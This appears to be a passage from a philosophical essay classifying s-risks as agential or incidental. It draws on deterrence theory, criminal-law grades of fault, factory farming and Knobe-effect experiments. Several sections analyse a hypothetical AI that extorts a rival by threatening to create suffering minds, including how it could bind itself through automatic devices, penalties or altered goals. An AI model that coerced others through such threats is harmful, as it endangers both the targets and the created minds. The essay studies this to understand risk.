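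In the model, the threatener always carries out a failed threat, though it would rather not. A bluff that worked just as often would be worth 8 at p = 0.8, because the threatener would avoid the loss from carrying it out. But if targets see through bluffs and yield to only 30% of them, bluffing is worth 3, and the threatener does better to commit to carrying out its threats, which is worth 7.6.

### How threateners bind themselves

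Schelling distinguishes threats from warnings. A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, because he would want to call them anyway. If he says he will shoot, he is making a threat, because he would presumably prefer not to when the time came. The threatener has no incentive to do what he threatens, either before the other side acts or afterwards, because "the threat and not its fulfillment gains the end". The target can work this out, so to be believed the threatener has to change his own incentives or give up his freedom to back down.

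The threatener can stake his reputation, or sign a contract with a third party that penalises him for backing down. In the model, he is better off by 2 if he backs down, so the penalty has to be larger than that. He can also put the outcome beyond his control, like a driver who speeds up until he can't stop and makes sure the other driver sees it. Or he can hand the decision to somebody with different motives. Schelling's examples include an agent whose salary depends on carrying out the threat and who bears none of the further losses, and sadists given the authority to punish. Finally, he can claim to want revenge so badly that he would ignore the loss to himself, though Schelling thinks this is probably easiest for people who really are vengeful.

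If everybody could see every commitment and respond rationally, threateners would rarely have to follow through. Schelling describes several ways this can fail. Both sides may commit themselves at the same moment. Messages may not arrive, or may not convey how firm the commitment is. A target can discourage a threat by seeming too stubborn to heed it, but only if he shows this before the threatener is committed. After a refusal, both sides would like to undo the commitment, but they want different ways of undoing it and may fail to agree.

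A sincere threatener may also back off. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling notes that nations have made threats sincerely and then changed their minds. So a commitment needs more than an honest intention at the time of the threat.

### Does a threatener intend the suffering?

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Gregory Kavka (1978) asked whether someone who makes this kind of commitment intends something evil. His main example is a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only if it really intends to retaliate, because its rival would probably discover a bluff through leaks or espionage. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people, and the fallout might destroy the human race. The nation knows that it would then have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

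Most people would say it is wrong to intend to do what one knows is wrong. Kavka calls this the Wrongful Intentions Principle, and it seems to cover conditional intentions too. Someone who plans to kill his neighbour if the neighbour insults him again, and refrains only because no insult comes, is about as bad as if he had killed him.

Kavka nevertheless argues that the nation is right to intend to retaliate, even though retaliating would be wrong. His reasons are that the intention will very likely prevent an enormous injustice, that probably nothing else can, and that the risk of actually retaliating is small. He adds that his conclusion doesn't require a purely utilitarian morality. It requires only that we should do what is most useful when a disaster involving grave injustice is at stake and the most useful act carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil.

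The principle fails here, he says, because it judges an intention only by the act intended. That usually works, since most intentions matter only because of the acts they lead to. But a deterrent intention itself affects what other people do. It is also "self-stultifying", because if it achieves its purpose, the intended act never takes place.

Kavka's remarks about desire bear most directly on s-risks. People normally form an intention because they want to do the thing intended, as an end or as a means. A deterrer wants to *have the intention*, accepts some risk that he will act on it, and may strongly want not to. Kavka concludes that a deterrer can want to adopt the intention without wanting to do evil, either as an end or as a means. If he is right, this is a problem even for the ends-and-means reading, because the threatener in the model seems to have exactly this structure of desires.

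Kavka argues that a rational and good agent can't form such an intention just by resolving to, because rational people don't intend to do what they know they will have conclusive reasons not to do. The agent must instead corrupt himself, for instance through re-education that leaves him preferring retribution to the lives of innocent people. Kavka compares him to a lazy student who enrols at a fine college hoping to pick up his classmates' habits.

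Rationality also makes it hard for an extortionist to commit to a threat, even though he has no virtue to lose. If the AI in the opening example cares only about its resources, it can foresee that it will have every reason not to carry out its threat once the target refuses. A firm decision isn't enough, so it has to build a machine that will carry out the threat, arrange a penalty for backing down, or alter its own goals. Which of these it chooses affects how we should class the suffering.

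Kavka's defender and the extortionist differ morally, since one is trying to prevent a wrong and the other is committing one. But this difference doesn't change the role that suffering plays in their plans.

In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, David Lewis (1984) describes two opposite ways to avoid Kavka's conclusion. One can say that it is wrong to form the intention, as Anthony Kenny did before Kavka wrote, or that it is right to act on it, as David Gauthier did later. Lewis sides with Kavka. He says that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are two actions, and that one can consistently approve of one and condemn the other. McMahan takes a related position in *Deterrence and Deontology*. He thinks there are strong moral arguments against nuclear deterrence, but that the wrongness of its conditional intention isn't one of them.

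Lewis asks what to think of the people who would launch the missiles. They did right by forming the intention to retaliate, but now they stand ready to commit a massacre purely for vengeance. He calls such a man "benefactor and fiend in one" and sees no need for a single verdict on him. He also thinks the puzzle has nothing to do with nuclear deterrence as the United States practises it. A nation might deter by pretending to have the intention, by making retaliation automatic, by making others fear uncontrolled rage, or by leaving everybody uncertain about what would happen.

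Those possibilities matter for s-risks because an extortionist, too, might frighten its target without ever intending to cause suffering, and then cause it anyway when a machine goes off or the extortionist acts out of anger.

### Judging the act or the policy

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) argues that we should sometimes judge a whole course of action instead of each act in it. He adapts a story from David Hume about two farmers whose crops ripen at different times. Each would do better if they harvested together. The second farmer will help the first only if he expects help in return, but when his own crops ripen, the first farmer will already have been helped and will be about to retire to Florida. If the first farmer looks only at what each act will bring him from that point on, he will have no reason to return the help, so he can't sincerely promise to, and both harvest alone.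 Gauthier says the first farmer's reason to return the help is that doing so belongs to the best course of action he could have chosen.

Gauthier applied this kind of reasoning to deterrence as well, as Lewis's reply shows, but later gave it up for threats and kept it for assurances. There is a good reason to treat the two differently. The farmer who keeps his word is still better off than if he had never given it, because helping with two harvests is better for him than harvesting alone. A threatener who carries out a failed threat gets −2, but he could have had 0 by not making it.

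That debate is about what it is rational to do. To class a threat that is carried out, we have to decide whether to look for the suffering's purpose in the final act or in the policy behind it, and the two lead to different answers.

If we look only at the act of carrying out the threat, the suffering in the model has no use. The threatener would let somebody remove it, and would give up as much as 2 to be released from carrying out the threat. The formal definition of intention that Ward and colleagues use supports the same conclusion. If the threatener were guaranteed the same 80% chance of compliance without making a threat, it would get 8, which is better than 7.6, so compliance alone accounts for its choice. Guaranteeing the suffering would get it nothing, because the target decides before any suffering takes place. An overseer's slaves, by contrast, work after he hurts them, so if the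 pain were guaranteed, the work would follow.

The suffering does have a use if we look at the policy as a whole. Suppose a threatener makes a thousand such threats, of which 800 succeed and 200 end in suffering. The threatener may not welcome the suffering in those 200 cases, but it differs from a factory's pollution, which a filter could remove without affecting what the factory makes. If targets learned that the victims would feel nothing, the other 800 might stop yielding. And if a target secretly arranged to anaesthetise the victims, a threatener who found out in time would look for another way to hurt them.

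It seems best to class a threat that is carried out by the policy behind it, rather than by the act alone. The threatener chose a plan that specified suffering if the target refused, and chose it because the target wanted to avoid that suffering. It intends that refusal will lead to suffering, and it makes this true. Judging by the act alone would also imply, implausibly, that the more pointless a torment is when it happens, the less deliberate it is.

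The drawback of this choice is that "agential" will cover some agents who, by the time the suffering begins, would be relieved if somebody stopped it. Earlier, the telling sign of intent was that an agent acts to restore suffering when it falls. A threatener does this before the refusal but may do the opposite afterwards.

### Four cases

Threateners don't all follow through for the same reason, and some of the suffering in a conflict has nothing to do with threats.

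**Reputation.** A threatener may carry out a failed threat so that later targets will believe him. Suppose that this raises the chance that the next target yields from 0.5 to 0.8. The next threat is then worth 7.6 instead of 4, and the gain of 3.6 exceeds the 2 that he loses by carrying out the failed one. The act then benefits him, as the policy does, and Lewis mentions staking one's reputation as a way the paradox can disappear. The suffering is a means to making later threats credible, just as torturing dissidents is a means to frightening everybody else. Schelling points out that a threatener can start with small threats and carry out the first few to show that he means the rest. The reputational motive weakens as the number of future targets shrinks, and it would give no reason to carry out a threat after a conflict that left no one else to threaten.

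If a threatener has bound himself with a penalty of 3 for backing down, he will carry out the threat and lose 2 instead. When the penalty depends on whether the victims suffer, he needs the suffering even at the last moment, so it is agential on the ends-and-means reading whether we judge the act or the policy. If he has instead bound himself by building an automatic device, nobody chooses at the last moment, so the suffering is agential on this reading only because of the policy behind the device.

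The foresight reading is also less clear about the device, because its builder may have thought it 80% likely that the target would yield, and so didn't know that he would cause suffering. Kavka distinguishes deliberately risking a killing, as when someone drives a sick person to hospital at a dangerous speed, from risking a *deliberate* killing, as when a mild young man joins a violent gang. The device's builder deliberately takes a risk of causing suffering. A threatener who instead changes himself, so that he will later want to carry out the threat, risks causing suffering deliberately, because he will know what he is doing if the target refuses.

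Kavka lists three kinds of agent who can retaliate on a person's behalf: machines, other people who are eager to punish, and the person's own future self. If the threatener hands the job to somebody who enjoys it, as in Schelling's example of the sadists, the suffering is agential on every reading, because that person wants it for its own sake even though the threatener wanted only compliance.

**Revenge.** An agent may carry out a threat because it wants to punish the target for refusing. This desire can begin as a strategy, since a threatener that makes itself vengeful to be credible stays vengeful when the threat fails. Lewis says much the same of his missile crews, who formed the intention to retaliate in order to protect their country but are vengeful now that they have it.

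Even a mild taste for revenge makes a threatener much less averse to carrying out its threats. Macé and colleagues note that a spiteful agent minds its own losses from conflict less, because it values its opponent's losses. If the threatener in the model valued a refuser's suffering at 0.02 per unit, the 100 units of suffering would exactly offset the 2 that it loses by carrying out the threat, and it would gain from making the threat however rarely the target yielded.

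Indiscriminate sadism is much less useful to a threatener. The agent that values every unit of suffering at +0.05 gains 5 and loses 2 by causing 100 units, so it would cause them even if the target yielded. The target would then gain nothing by yielding. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling argues that coercion works only if the victim believes he can avoid the pain by complying. The threatener must therefore get little satisfaction from the victim's pain compared with what the victim could do for it. An avenger's threats are believable, and so is its promise to leave obedient targets alone. A sadist's threats are believable too, but it has trouble making that promise convincing.

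On the ends-only reading, the classification of a carried-out threat depends largely on whom the avenger wants to hurt. If the AI in the opening example creates minds in agony to punish its rival, it wants the rival's distress as an end and the minds' agony only as a means. The rival's distress would then be agential and the astronomical suffering incidental, which is surely the wrong way round for anyone worried about s-risks.

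Schelling observes that war always causes pain and grief, but that traditional military science treats them as incidental. He separates brute force from coercion by purpose. Soldiers who hunted down Comanches to exterminate them used brute force, while soldiers who raided Comanche villages to make the survivors behave used coercion, though the Comanches may have suffered much the same in both cases. The German offensive at Verdun could be described either way. If the aim was to remove French infantry as a military obstacle, the Germans needed the soldiers dead or disabled, and the agony was a side effect. If the aim was to make the loss of sons and husbands so unbearable that France would surrender, the grief was a means.

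Baumann counts large-scale warfare among agential s-risks partly because the combatants may suffer. On the ends-and-means reading, that suffering is mostly incidental. His stronger reason is that extreme conflict reinforces sadism, tribalism and retributivism, so suffering that began as a by-product can become a goal. Schelling gives the example of the exceptionally bloody slaughter when Jerusalem fell to the Crusaders in 1099. He cites a historian's explanation that besiegers who had endured more than they could inflict took it out on the people inside.

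| Why the suffering happens | Ends-only | Ends-and-means | Foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| To keep up a reputation | incidental | agential, unless a fake would do | agential |
| To avoid a penalty for backing down | incidental | agential | agential |
| An automatic device goes off | incidental | agential if we judge the policy | agential if the builder expected a refusal, otherwise doubtful |
| Revenge | agential for those the avenger wants to hurt | agential | agential |
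| By-product of fighting | incidental | incidental | agential |

DiGiovanni's account of conflict between AIs covers more than one of these rows. He compares such conflict to past wars, where much of the suffering was a by-product, and then describes AIs that create something bad as a tactic. On the ends-and-means reading, only the tactic counts as agential.

### Why threats pick out suffering

Schelling notes that force works against weeds and floods as well as armies, but hurting works only on a victim that can feel pain or has something to lose. A driver can't get his way by threatening to collide with an unmanned vehicle. Schelling adds that using the power to hurt requires knowing what an adversary treasures and fears.

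Suppose the target would lose 10 by giving in, and thinks the threatener will follow through with probability q. A threat to cause 100 units of suffering is then enough to make the target give in if 100 × w × q is greater than 10, where w is how much the target minds each unit.

| How much the target minds each unit (w) | How likely the threat must seem (q) |
|---|---|
| 0 | never yields |
| 0.05 | never yields |
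| 0.2 | more than 50% |
| 1 | more than 10% |

A target that minds suffering very much will give in to a threat of it even if the threat is probably a bluff. Threats of suffering don't work on a target that doesn't mind it at all, so the threatener has to threaten something else that the target values. Against a paperclip maximiser, for example, it would threaten to destroy paperclips. The same threatener, with the same goals, might therefore cause astronomical suffering in a conflict with one opponent and only destroy paperclips in a conflict with another.

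Threats differ from most other sources of s-risk in that a threatener causes suffering because somebody else cares about it. A sadist, by contrast, causes suffering because of his own values, and a meat producer because of his methods. A threatener might also exploit the target's concern for others by hurting people the target loves or feels responsible for. It can therefore make sense for an agent to adopt a surrogate goal, a harmless extra goal meant to draw threats away from what it really values.

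Schelling retells an account of the Bhats and Charans, bards in western India who escorted treasure and guaranteed agreements. If robbers approached, a bard would threaten to wound and finally kill himself, or to behead his own child. The bard had far more to lose than the robbers did, and his death would have been of no use to him. But the robbers feared the disgrace and having his blood on their heads, and according to the account this was generally enough to deter them. The bards reportedly never hesitated to sacrifice their lives, and the standing of their caste depended on it. They had staked their reputation in the way Schelling describes, and they chose a harm that their targets were known to dread.

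The target's beliefs about what can suffer determine what the threatener has to produce, and those beliefs may be wrong. If the target thought that very simple programs could suffer, a threatener could run a great many of them, and carrying out the threat might hurt nobody. Threatening to hurt some kind of mind would not work if the target wrongly believed that such minds felt nothing. How much suffering a failed threat causes therefore depends partly on how accurate the target's theory of consciousness is.

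## Is suffering from indifference or negligence always incidental?

A threat to cause suffering works only on someone who minds that suffering. Most of the suffering that Baumann calls incidental happens because the people who cause it don't mind it enough. They may be indifferent, or they may prefer an alternative without the suffering but refuse to make the sacrifices it requires.

Neither attitude fits someone who doesn't realise that anybody is suffering. One farm owner may know how his hens live and be distressed by it, while another has never wondered but would be upset to find out. Both cause incidental suffering on the ends-only and ends-and-means readings. On the foresight reading, whether the suffering is incidental depends on what each owner realised.

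### Four grades of fault

Criminal law ranks degrees of fault. The American Law Institute published the *Model Penal Code* in 1962 as a template for state legislatures, and it influenced the fault provisions of twenty-five US states, according to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022).

Under the Code, a person causes a result *purposely* if causing it is his "conscious object", and *knowingly* if he is aware that his conduct is practically certain to cause it. He causes it *recklessly* if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it, and *negligently* if he should have been aware of such a risk but wasn't. For recklessness and negligence, his conduct must also fall grossly short of that of a law-abiding or reasonable person in his situation.

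The Code has no separate grade for wilful blindness, which means avoiding evidence in order not to know. Under the nearest provision, a person counts as knowing an existing fact if he is aware of a high probability that it is true, unless he actually believes that it isn't. This standard is lower than the practical certainty that the Code requires for knowledge of results.

The difference could matter a great deal for artificial minds. Suppose a company runs a huge number of programs to do its accounts, and thinks there is an 80% chance that such programs can suffer. Whether they can suffer is a fact about the programs, so a lawyer could argue that an 80% chance is enough for the company to count as knowing. If we instead treat the suffering as a result of running the programs, 80% is well short of practical certainty, and the company is only reckless.

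The table shows how the company's state of mind affects the classification.

| State of mind | The company... | Ends-and-means reading | Foresight reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | hurts the programs to make them work faster | agential | agential |
| Knowledge | is practically certain that they suffer, and has no use for the suffering | incidental | agential |
| Wilful blindness | thinks it highly likely that they suffer, and refuses to test them | incidental | agential, if a high probability is enough |
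| Recklessness | thinks there is a 20% chance that they suffer | incidental | doubtful |
| Negligence | never asked, though any competent engineer would have | incidental | incidental |
| Innocent ignorance | had no way of finding out | incidental | incidental |

Recklessness is the doubtful case because the company knowingly takes a risk but doesn't know that it is causing suffering, and probably isn't. Duff thinks that when an agent expects a bad side effect but isn't certain of it, whether we should say he caused it intentionally depends partly on how serious it is and whether he took adequate precautions. On that view, a company that tested its programs carefully and accepted a small remaining risk would be less likely to count as causing suffering intentionally than one that didn't bother to test them.

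Recklessness about many separate risks can amount to knowledge that some suffering will result. If a company runs 100 kinds of program, each with an independent 20% chance of being able to suffer, we should expect about 20 kinds to suffer, and the chance that none does is about one in five billion. The company may be unsure about each kind, but it can be practically certain that it is causing suffering. If all the chances depend on a single question, such as whether any computer can feel, the chance that any of them suffers stays at 20% however many kinds the company runs.

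Taking even a small risk can be reckless. In Duff's account of the legal definition, whether a risk is reasonable depends on how probable and serious the harm is, compared with the value of the action that creates it. Taking a 1% chance of tormenting a trillion minds to save some electricity looks unreasonable by that standard. But the Code also requires the risk to be "substantial", and it's unclear whether 1% is.

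Wilful blindness usually shows that somebody cares. A company that didn't mind whether its programs suffered, and had no critics, would have no reason to refuse a free test for suffering. A company that refuses probably expects the result to harm it, for example by driving away customers or upsetting its staff. It therefore differs from Baumann's indifferent agent, although its programs may suffer just as much.

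Negligence differs from innocent ignorance in that the agent could have known. Duff discusses *Elliott v C*, a case about a girl of fourteen, less intelligent than most people her age, who started a fire that burnt down a shed. The appeal court reluctantly held that she was reckless because the risk would have been obvious to an ordinary prudent person, even if she wouldn't have noticed it had she thought about it. Duff objects that she may have been unable to notice the risk, rather than careless. He thinks negligence is a fault only in someone who could have taken more care. The makers of Daniel's voiceless minds, who never notice their creations' suffering, could therefore be negligent or innocent, depending on whether anyone had worked out how to detect suffering in such a mind.

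### Failing to notice because one doesn't care

Lawyers commonly separate recklessness from negligence by asking whether the person was aware of the risk. Duff argues that this is the wrong test. He defines recklessness as "practical indifference", an attitude people can show by consciously taking a risk, and sometimes by failing to notice one.

Duff's main example is a Scottish case in which two young men robbed somebody, and one of them, Mr Miller, hit the victim on the head with a piece of wood so hard that he died. Even if Miller was so intent on the robbery that it never occurred to him that the blow might kill, Duff thinks he was reckless of the victim's life, because nobody who cared at all about that life could have missed the danger. He compares Miller to a bridegroom who is in the pub and forgets his wedding. Telling the bride that he forgot won't console her, because forgetting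 shows how little he cared.

Not every failure to notice a risk shows indifference to it. A sailor called Faulkner went to steal rum from his ship's spirit room, lit a match to see, and started a fire that destroyed the ship. The danger was obvious, but the fire put his own life at risk too, so it's hard to believe that he was indifferent to it. Duff calls him grossly negligent, and suggests that a jury should ask how the person could have missed the risk other than by not caring about it.

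Both kinds of oversight could occur on a large scale. Makers of artificial minds who check their programs for every fault that might lose them money, but never ask whether the programs suffer, resemble the bridegroom. Makers who investigate the question conscientiously but make a mistake in the analysis resemble a careless version of the sailor. When somebody points out the suffering, the careless makers will probably be horrified and the indifferent ones will carry on. Duff tests for awareness in a similar way, by imagining that a bystander asks the person whether he realises that he might kill someone. "Of course I do" would show that he knew, and "Good heavens" that he didn't.

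One might object that nobody can accept a risk he hasn't noticed. Miller may have cared too little about other people's lives, but he didn't weigh this victim's life against the money and choose the money. A robber who noticed the danger and went ahead passed up a chance to hold back, which Miller, in a sense, never had. The difference between indifference and inattention also matters less when the stakes are very high. If a trillion minds might be in agony, being too distracted to check seems almost as bad as not caring.

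These objections concern blame and matter less for sorting causes. Whichever side is right, someone who hasn't noticed the suffering doesn't intend it as an end or a means and doesn't foresee it, so it is incidental on all three readings. An agent can therefore be to blame for suffering that is still incidental. On Duff's view, Miller is about as culpable as a robber who knew the risk, but an indifferent civilisation that never noticed its victims would not cause an agential s-risk.

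Duff also argues that awareness doesn't require a conscious thought. A driver who slows before a sharp bend knows about it, even if she is thinking about lunch. Her knowledge shows in how she drives and in her lack of surprise when the road turns. This makes it easier to apply the foresight reading to organisations and machines, whose thoughts, if any, we can't inspect. If a company removes the distress signals from its programs' output before customers see them, it behaves as though it knows what the signals mean.

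### Factory farming

According to DiGiovanni, the rise of factory farming may have caused a large fraction of all the suffering in Earth's history. People have killed at least 10 billion land animals for meat every year since 1970, and by 2020 they were killing about 70 billion a year. Not all of these animals lived on factory farms, and the figures leave out fish.

People can be at fault to different degrees for the same hen's suffering. The farm's owner is practically certain that the hen suffers. One shopper suspects it and turns off a documentary that would confirm it, another has never thought about it, and a small child has no way of knowing. On the foresight reading, the owner's knowledge makes the suffering agential whatever the shoppers know, because it takes only one agent in the causal chain who knowingly causes it.

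Baumann's two attitudes differ in how much an owner would pay to avoid the suffering. An indifferent owner would pay nothing, while a mildly regretful one would pay something, but less than avoiding it costs. Suppose better housing would add $6 a year to the cost of keeping a hen. If an owner refuses to pay for it, we learn only that the most he would pay is less than $6. We could narrow this down by offering a subsidy. If he would build the new housing with a subsidy of $5 but not with $4, the most he would pay is between $1 and $2 per hen, so he isn't indifferent.

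Competition makes it harder to infer how much an owner cares about his hens from what he will pay to reduce their suffering. If he earns $3 a hen and pays the $6 himself, he loses $3 a hen and will eventually have to close, and a competitor with cages will probably take over his customers. The hens would be no better off. He might refuse to pay because he expects it to achieve nothing, even if he would gladly pay $6 for a lasting improvement. We would learn more from how he votes on a law that also binds his competitors.

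A reform that costs little per animal can still look expensive in total. At $1 per animal, a reform covering 70 billion animals would cost $70 billion a year, which is less than $9 for each person on Earth. Meat production could become an s-risk without people becoming much crueller than they are now. This would happen if the number of animals grew a thousandfold and a humane alternative, though still cheap per animal, kept costing slightly more than people would pay.

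### Would most people call it intentional?

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, tested how people use the word "intentionally" for side effects. He gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories. In one, a vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will raise profits but harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. They start the programme, and the environment is harmed. The other story is the same except that the programme helps the environment, and the chairman doesn't care about helping it.

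In the harm story, 82% of people said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. In the help story, only 23% said he had helped it intentionally. Knobe then gave 42 people a military version, in which a lieutenant cares only about taking a hill. In one story he knows the order will send his soldiers into the line of fire, and in the other he knows it will take them out of it. The results were similar.

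Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, repeated the experiment with far more people. They gave the chairman stories to a large random sample of the German population and found a bigger difference than nearly all previous studies had. The size of the effect varied with gender, migration status and whether the respondent was a manager.

| Study | People | Said the harm was intentional | Said the help was intentional |
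|---|---|---|---|
| Knobe, chairman | 78 | 82% | 23% |
| Knobe, lieutenant | 42 | 77% | 30% |
| Schmidt-Petri and colleagues, chairman | 2,295 | 90.5% | 7.5% |

At least one replication attempt has failed. Rasouli Manesh, in *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, wrote eight harm stories and eight help stories and gave each to 26 Iranian university students. None of the stories produced the expected pattern. The group was small but would be large enough to reveal a gap like the German one, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The difference may come from the new stories, the language or the students. The chairman result looks solid, but it may not extend to every culture or every kind of side effect.

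Researchers disagree about why people answer this way. Knobe suggests that people call the harm intentional because they blame the agent for it. His participants rated the agents in the harm stories an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame, but rated those in the help stories only 1.4 for praise. The more praise or blame people gave, the more likely they were to call the side effect intentional (r = .53). Adams and Steadman accept that people talk this way but doubt that it reveals their concept of intentional action. They suggest that people may call the harm intentional mainly because "he didn't do it intentionally" would sound like an excuse. The review *The Knobe Effect* similarly divides the proposed explanations into those that appeal to our concept of intentional action and those that don't.

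Duff described the same asymmetry more than a decade before Knobe's experiment. Suppose someone opens a factory in an area of high unemployment just because labour is cheap there. He knows he will benefit the unemployed, but Duff says he doesn't do so intentionally, because the benefit is no part of his reason for acting. If he knows the factory will do harm, Duff says he does cause the harm intentionally, because it was a reason not to go ahead. On this account, calling a side effect intentional means holding the agent answerable for it, and people don't deserve credit for good effects they didn't aim at.

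So people who disagree about what matters will disagree about what is intentional. Duff's example is an examiner who fails a bad thesis, knowing this will end the student's career. Someone who thinks examiners should consider careers will say he ruined hers intentionally, and the examiner will reply that her career wasn't his concern. Similarly, a vegetarian may say a farmer makes his hens suffer intentionally, and a farmer who doesn't think their suffering is a reason to act differently will deny it. If "agential" followed everyday usage, the classification would depend on moral views about the victims, and the suffering people take least seriously would be the most likely to be classed as incidental.

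Kirfel and Phillips (2022) found that breaking a norm influences these judgements mostly when the agent knows he is breaking it. Their evidence suggests that people are less likely to think about what else an agent could have done when he is ignorant. So the everyday sense of "intentionally" seems to cover harm the agent knows about but not harm from negligence, which makes it close to the foresight reading.

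If an industry knowingly made astronomical numbers of animals suffer for profit, Baumann and DiGiovanni would both class the suffering as incidental. Most of the German participants would probably say that the industry caused it intentionally. The typology doesn't need to change, since a technical term can differ from the ordinary word, but someone who hears that an s-risk is "not intentional" may wrongly conclude that nobody foresaw it. Knobe's experiments also don't cover Baumann's more sympathetic agent. Knobe's chairman says that he doesn't care at all, and people might answer differently about one who was sorry and went ahead anyway.

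### Suffering that nobody decides on

How much the world's hens suffer depends on the choices of millions of buyers and many thousands of producers, and nobody decides the total. Those choices may be a poor guide to what the same people would accept if they decided together.

Suppose a million people each eat the eggs of one hen. Freeing a hen from her cage costs $6 a year, and each person would pay $10 a year to have all million hens free. If only one person buys free-range eggs, he spends $6 to free one hen, which at that rate is worth a thousandth of a cent to him, so nobody does it. If a law made everyone pay the $6, each would get something he values at $10. Judging by what they buy, these people won't pay $6 to free a hen, but they don't quite fit either of Baumann's attitudes, because they would pay it if everyone else did.

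Large organisations can divide up knowledge as well as decisions. Suppose one engineer knows that a program has the features that make a mind capable of pain, but thinks the company has run it only once. A manager knows that the company runs a billion copies, but not that the program has these features. No one knows that a billion minds may be in pain, although the engineer and the manager together have the information to work this out. On the foresight reading, the suffering is incidental if only individuals can know things, and perhaps agential if a company can. Anyone who kept the engineer and the manager apart so that nobody would put the facts together was wilfully blind.

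Can a group intend suffering that no member intends? Under the *Model Penal Code*, a "person" can be a corporation or an unincorporated association, so a company can be guilty of an offense. This definition doesn't explain how a company can have a conscious object of its own. But groups can adopt plans that every member opposes. Suppose a board of three must decide whether its automated system should punish slow programs with pain. Under the board's rules, the system will do so if a majority agrees with each of three statements.

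| | Output must rise | Only pain would raise it | Using pain is acceptable | Wants the punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | yes | yes | no | no |
| Ben | yes | no | yes | no |
| Carla | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each statement passes by two votes to one, so the system starts to punish programs, although all three members were against it. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma. The board's plan uses pain as a means, and if the punishments stopped hurting, the system would have to find others that did. If we count the board as an agent, the suffering is therefore agential on the ends-and-means reading, by the test of whether an agent acts to restore suffering when it falls. Each member consented to the rules and could have resigned, which makes them responsible for the punishment but doesn't show that any of them wanted it.

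Markets are different because they have no procedure for adopting a plan. If a new breed of hen felt less pain and cost the same to keep, no buyer or producer would have a reason to go back to the old one. If a country banned cages, production might move to a country that allowed them, but this would be to restore the low price, and buyers and producers would do the same if the cheapest method were painless. Suffering that markets cause is therefore usually incidental on the ends-and-means reading. The exception is a market in which people pay for the suffering itself.

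The foresight reading gives a less stable answer for markets. Almost everyone involved may know that animals suffer, but each buyer buys so little that the same amount of suffering would have happened without him. If knowingly causing suffering requires making a difference to it, perhaps no buyer knowingly causes it. The producers still do, since they build the cages and put the hens in them.

### Leaving suffering alone

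A civilisation could also let astronomical suffering continue without having started it. If the victims are animals already living in the wild, Baumann calls the s-risk natural, a category that is supposed to involve no powerful agents. But he says in a footnote that "risk" here covers the possibility that we won't do what we could to reduce such suffering. DiGiovanni likewise says that natural s-risks could arise because future civilisations don't prioritise reducing unnecessary suffering. Some natural s-risks therefore do involve powerful agents, as bystanders.

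The same attitude can lie behind natural and incidental s-risks. Suppose a civilisation would give up at most 2 units of value to prevent one planet's worth of wild suffering. It finds a planet full of suffering animals and leaves them as they are, because relieving their suffering would mean giving up 5 units. It also finds a barren planet and stocks it with wildlife, because it would enjoy doing so and gain 3 units. The suffering on the first planet is natural and on the second incidental, although the civilisation cares equally little about both.

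Criminal law draws a similar line between acts and omissions, but a duty to act can make an omission criminal. Under the *Model Penal Code*, failing to act can be a crime only if the law defining the offence says so or the law otherwise imposes a duty to act. Duff discusses a bystander who sees somebody drowning and could save her at a small risk to himself. In English law, he is responsible for her death only if he has a special duty to care for her, perhaps because of their relationship. Without such a duty, the law doesn't even treat him as having *failed* to save her, whatever we think of him morally.

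Baumann's border depends on where the suffering came from, not on duties. This is an advantage, since people disagree widely about whether we owe wild animals any help. We could apply the border by asking whether the animals would have suffered if the civilisation had never existed.

| What the civilisation does | Would the animals have suffered without it? | Kind of s-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks a barren planet with wildlife | no | incidental |
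| Contaminates a barren planet with microbes, from which animals evolve | no | incidental |
| Finds wildlife and leaves it alone | yes | natural |
| Relieves the animals' suffering for a while, then stops | yes | natural |
| Deflects an asteroid that would have killed all the animals | not after the impact | incidental |

The asteroid case is hard to classify. The civilisation seems only to have protected existing wildlife, yet all the suffering after the date when the asteroid would have hit depends on what it did. Someone who calls that suffering natural must be classifying it by where the animals came from rather than by whether anyone's action made a difference. Contamination is also hard to classify, because the agents could be long dead and may never have imagined that animals would evolve.

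When people spread wildlife to other planets, their motives can determine whether the animals' suffering is incidental. Most people who did it out of love for nature would presumably be happy with animals that lived and behaved in the same way but never suffered. For them the suffering would be a side effect. But a purist might reject such animals because he thinks nature without real fear and pain would be fake. The suffering is then part of what he wants, as it is for a spectator who insists that the victims really feel what happens to them. His planet would be an agential s-risk on the ends-and-means reading, even if he had no ill will towards any animal.

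Someone could also leave existing suffering alone *because* he wants it. Suppose a sadist finds a planet of suffering animals and could relieve them without giving anything up, but does nothing because he enjoys their suffering. The formal definition of intention that Ward and colleagues use compares policies, and doing nothing counts as a policy. If the suffering were guaranteed whatever he did, he would do equally well by attempting to relieve it, so under this definition he intends it. An indifferent civilisation that does nothing because relief would lower its utility by 5 doesn't intend the suffering, since attempting relief would still lower its utility by 5 if the suffering were guaranteed.

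The suffering on the sadist's planet therefore began naturally but continues because he intends it to. Whether it is an agential s-risk under DiGiovanni's definition depends on whether the sadist *causes* it by declining to stop it. It seems better to say that he does, at least from when he could have ended it without sacrificing anything. He would behave much as if he had created the animals himself, and if someone else tried to relieve them, he would have a reason to interfere.

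## Which kind is likely to cause more suffering?

Baumann leaves open how likely and how severe each kind of s-risk is, and recommends further research on which kind involves the most expected suffering. The main reason to expect more suffering from incidental s-risks is that few agents want suffering and many are indifferent to it. But an agent that aims at suffering can probably produce far more of it with the same resources, which is the main reason to worry more about agential s-risks.

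### How many agents want suffering?

Brauner and Grosse-Holz set out both arguments in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018). To judge whether a future in which humanity survives would be good overall, they asked how future agents' preferences might relate to ours. Future agents might want what we would want after careful reflection, the exact opposite, or things we don't care about either way. Because the space of possible preferences is vast, they think future agents are much more likely to want something unrelated to our values than to want the opposite. For example, a paperclip maximiser has nothing against flourishing lives.

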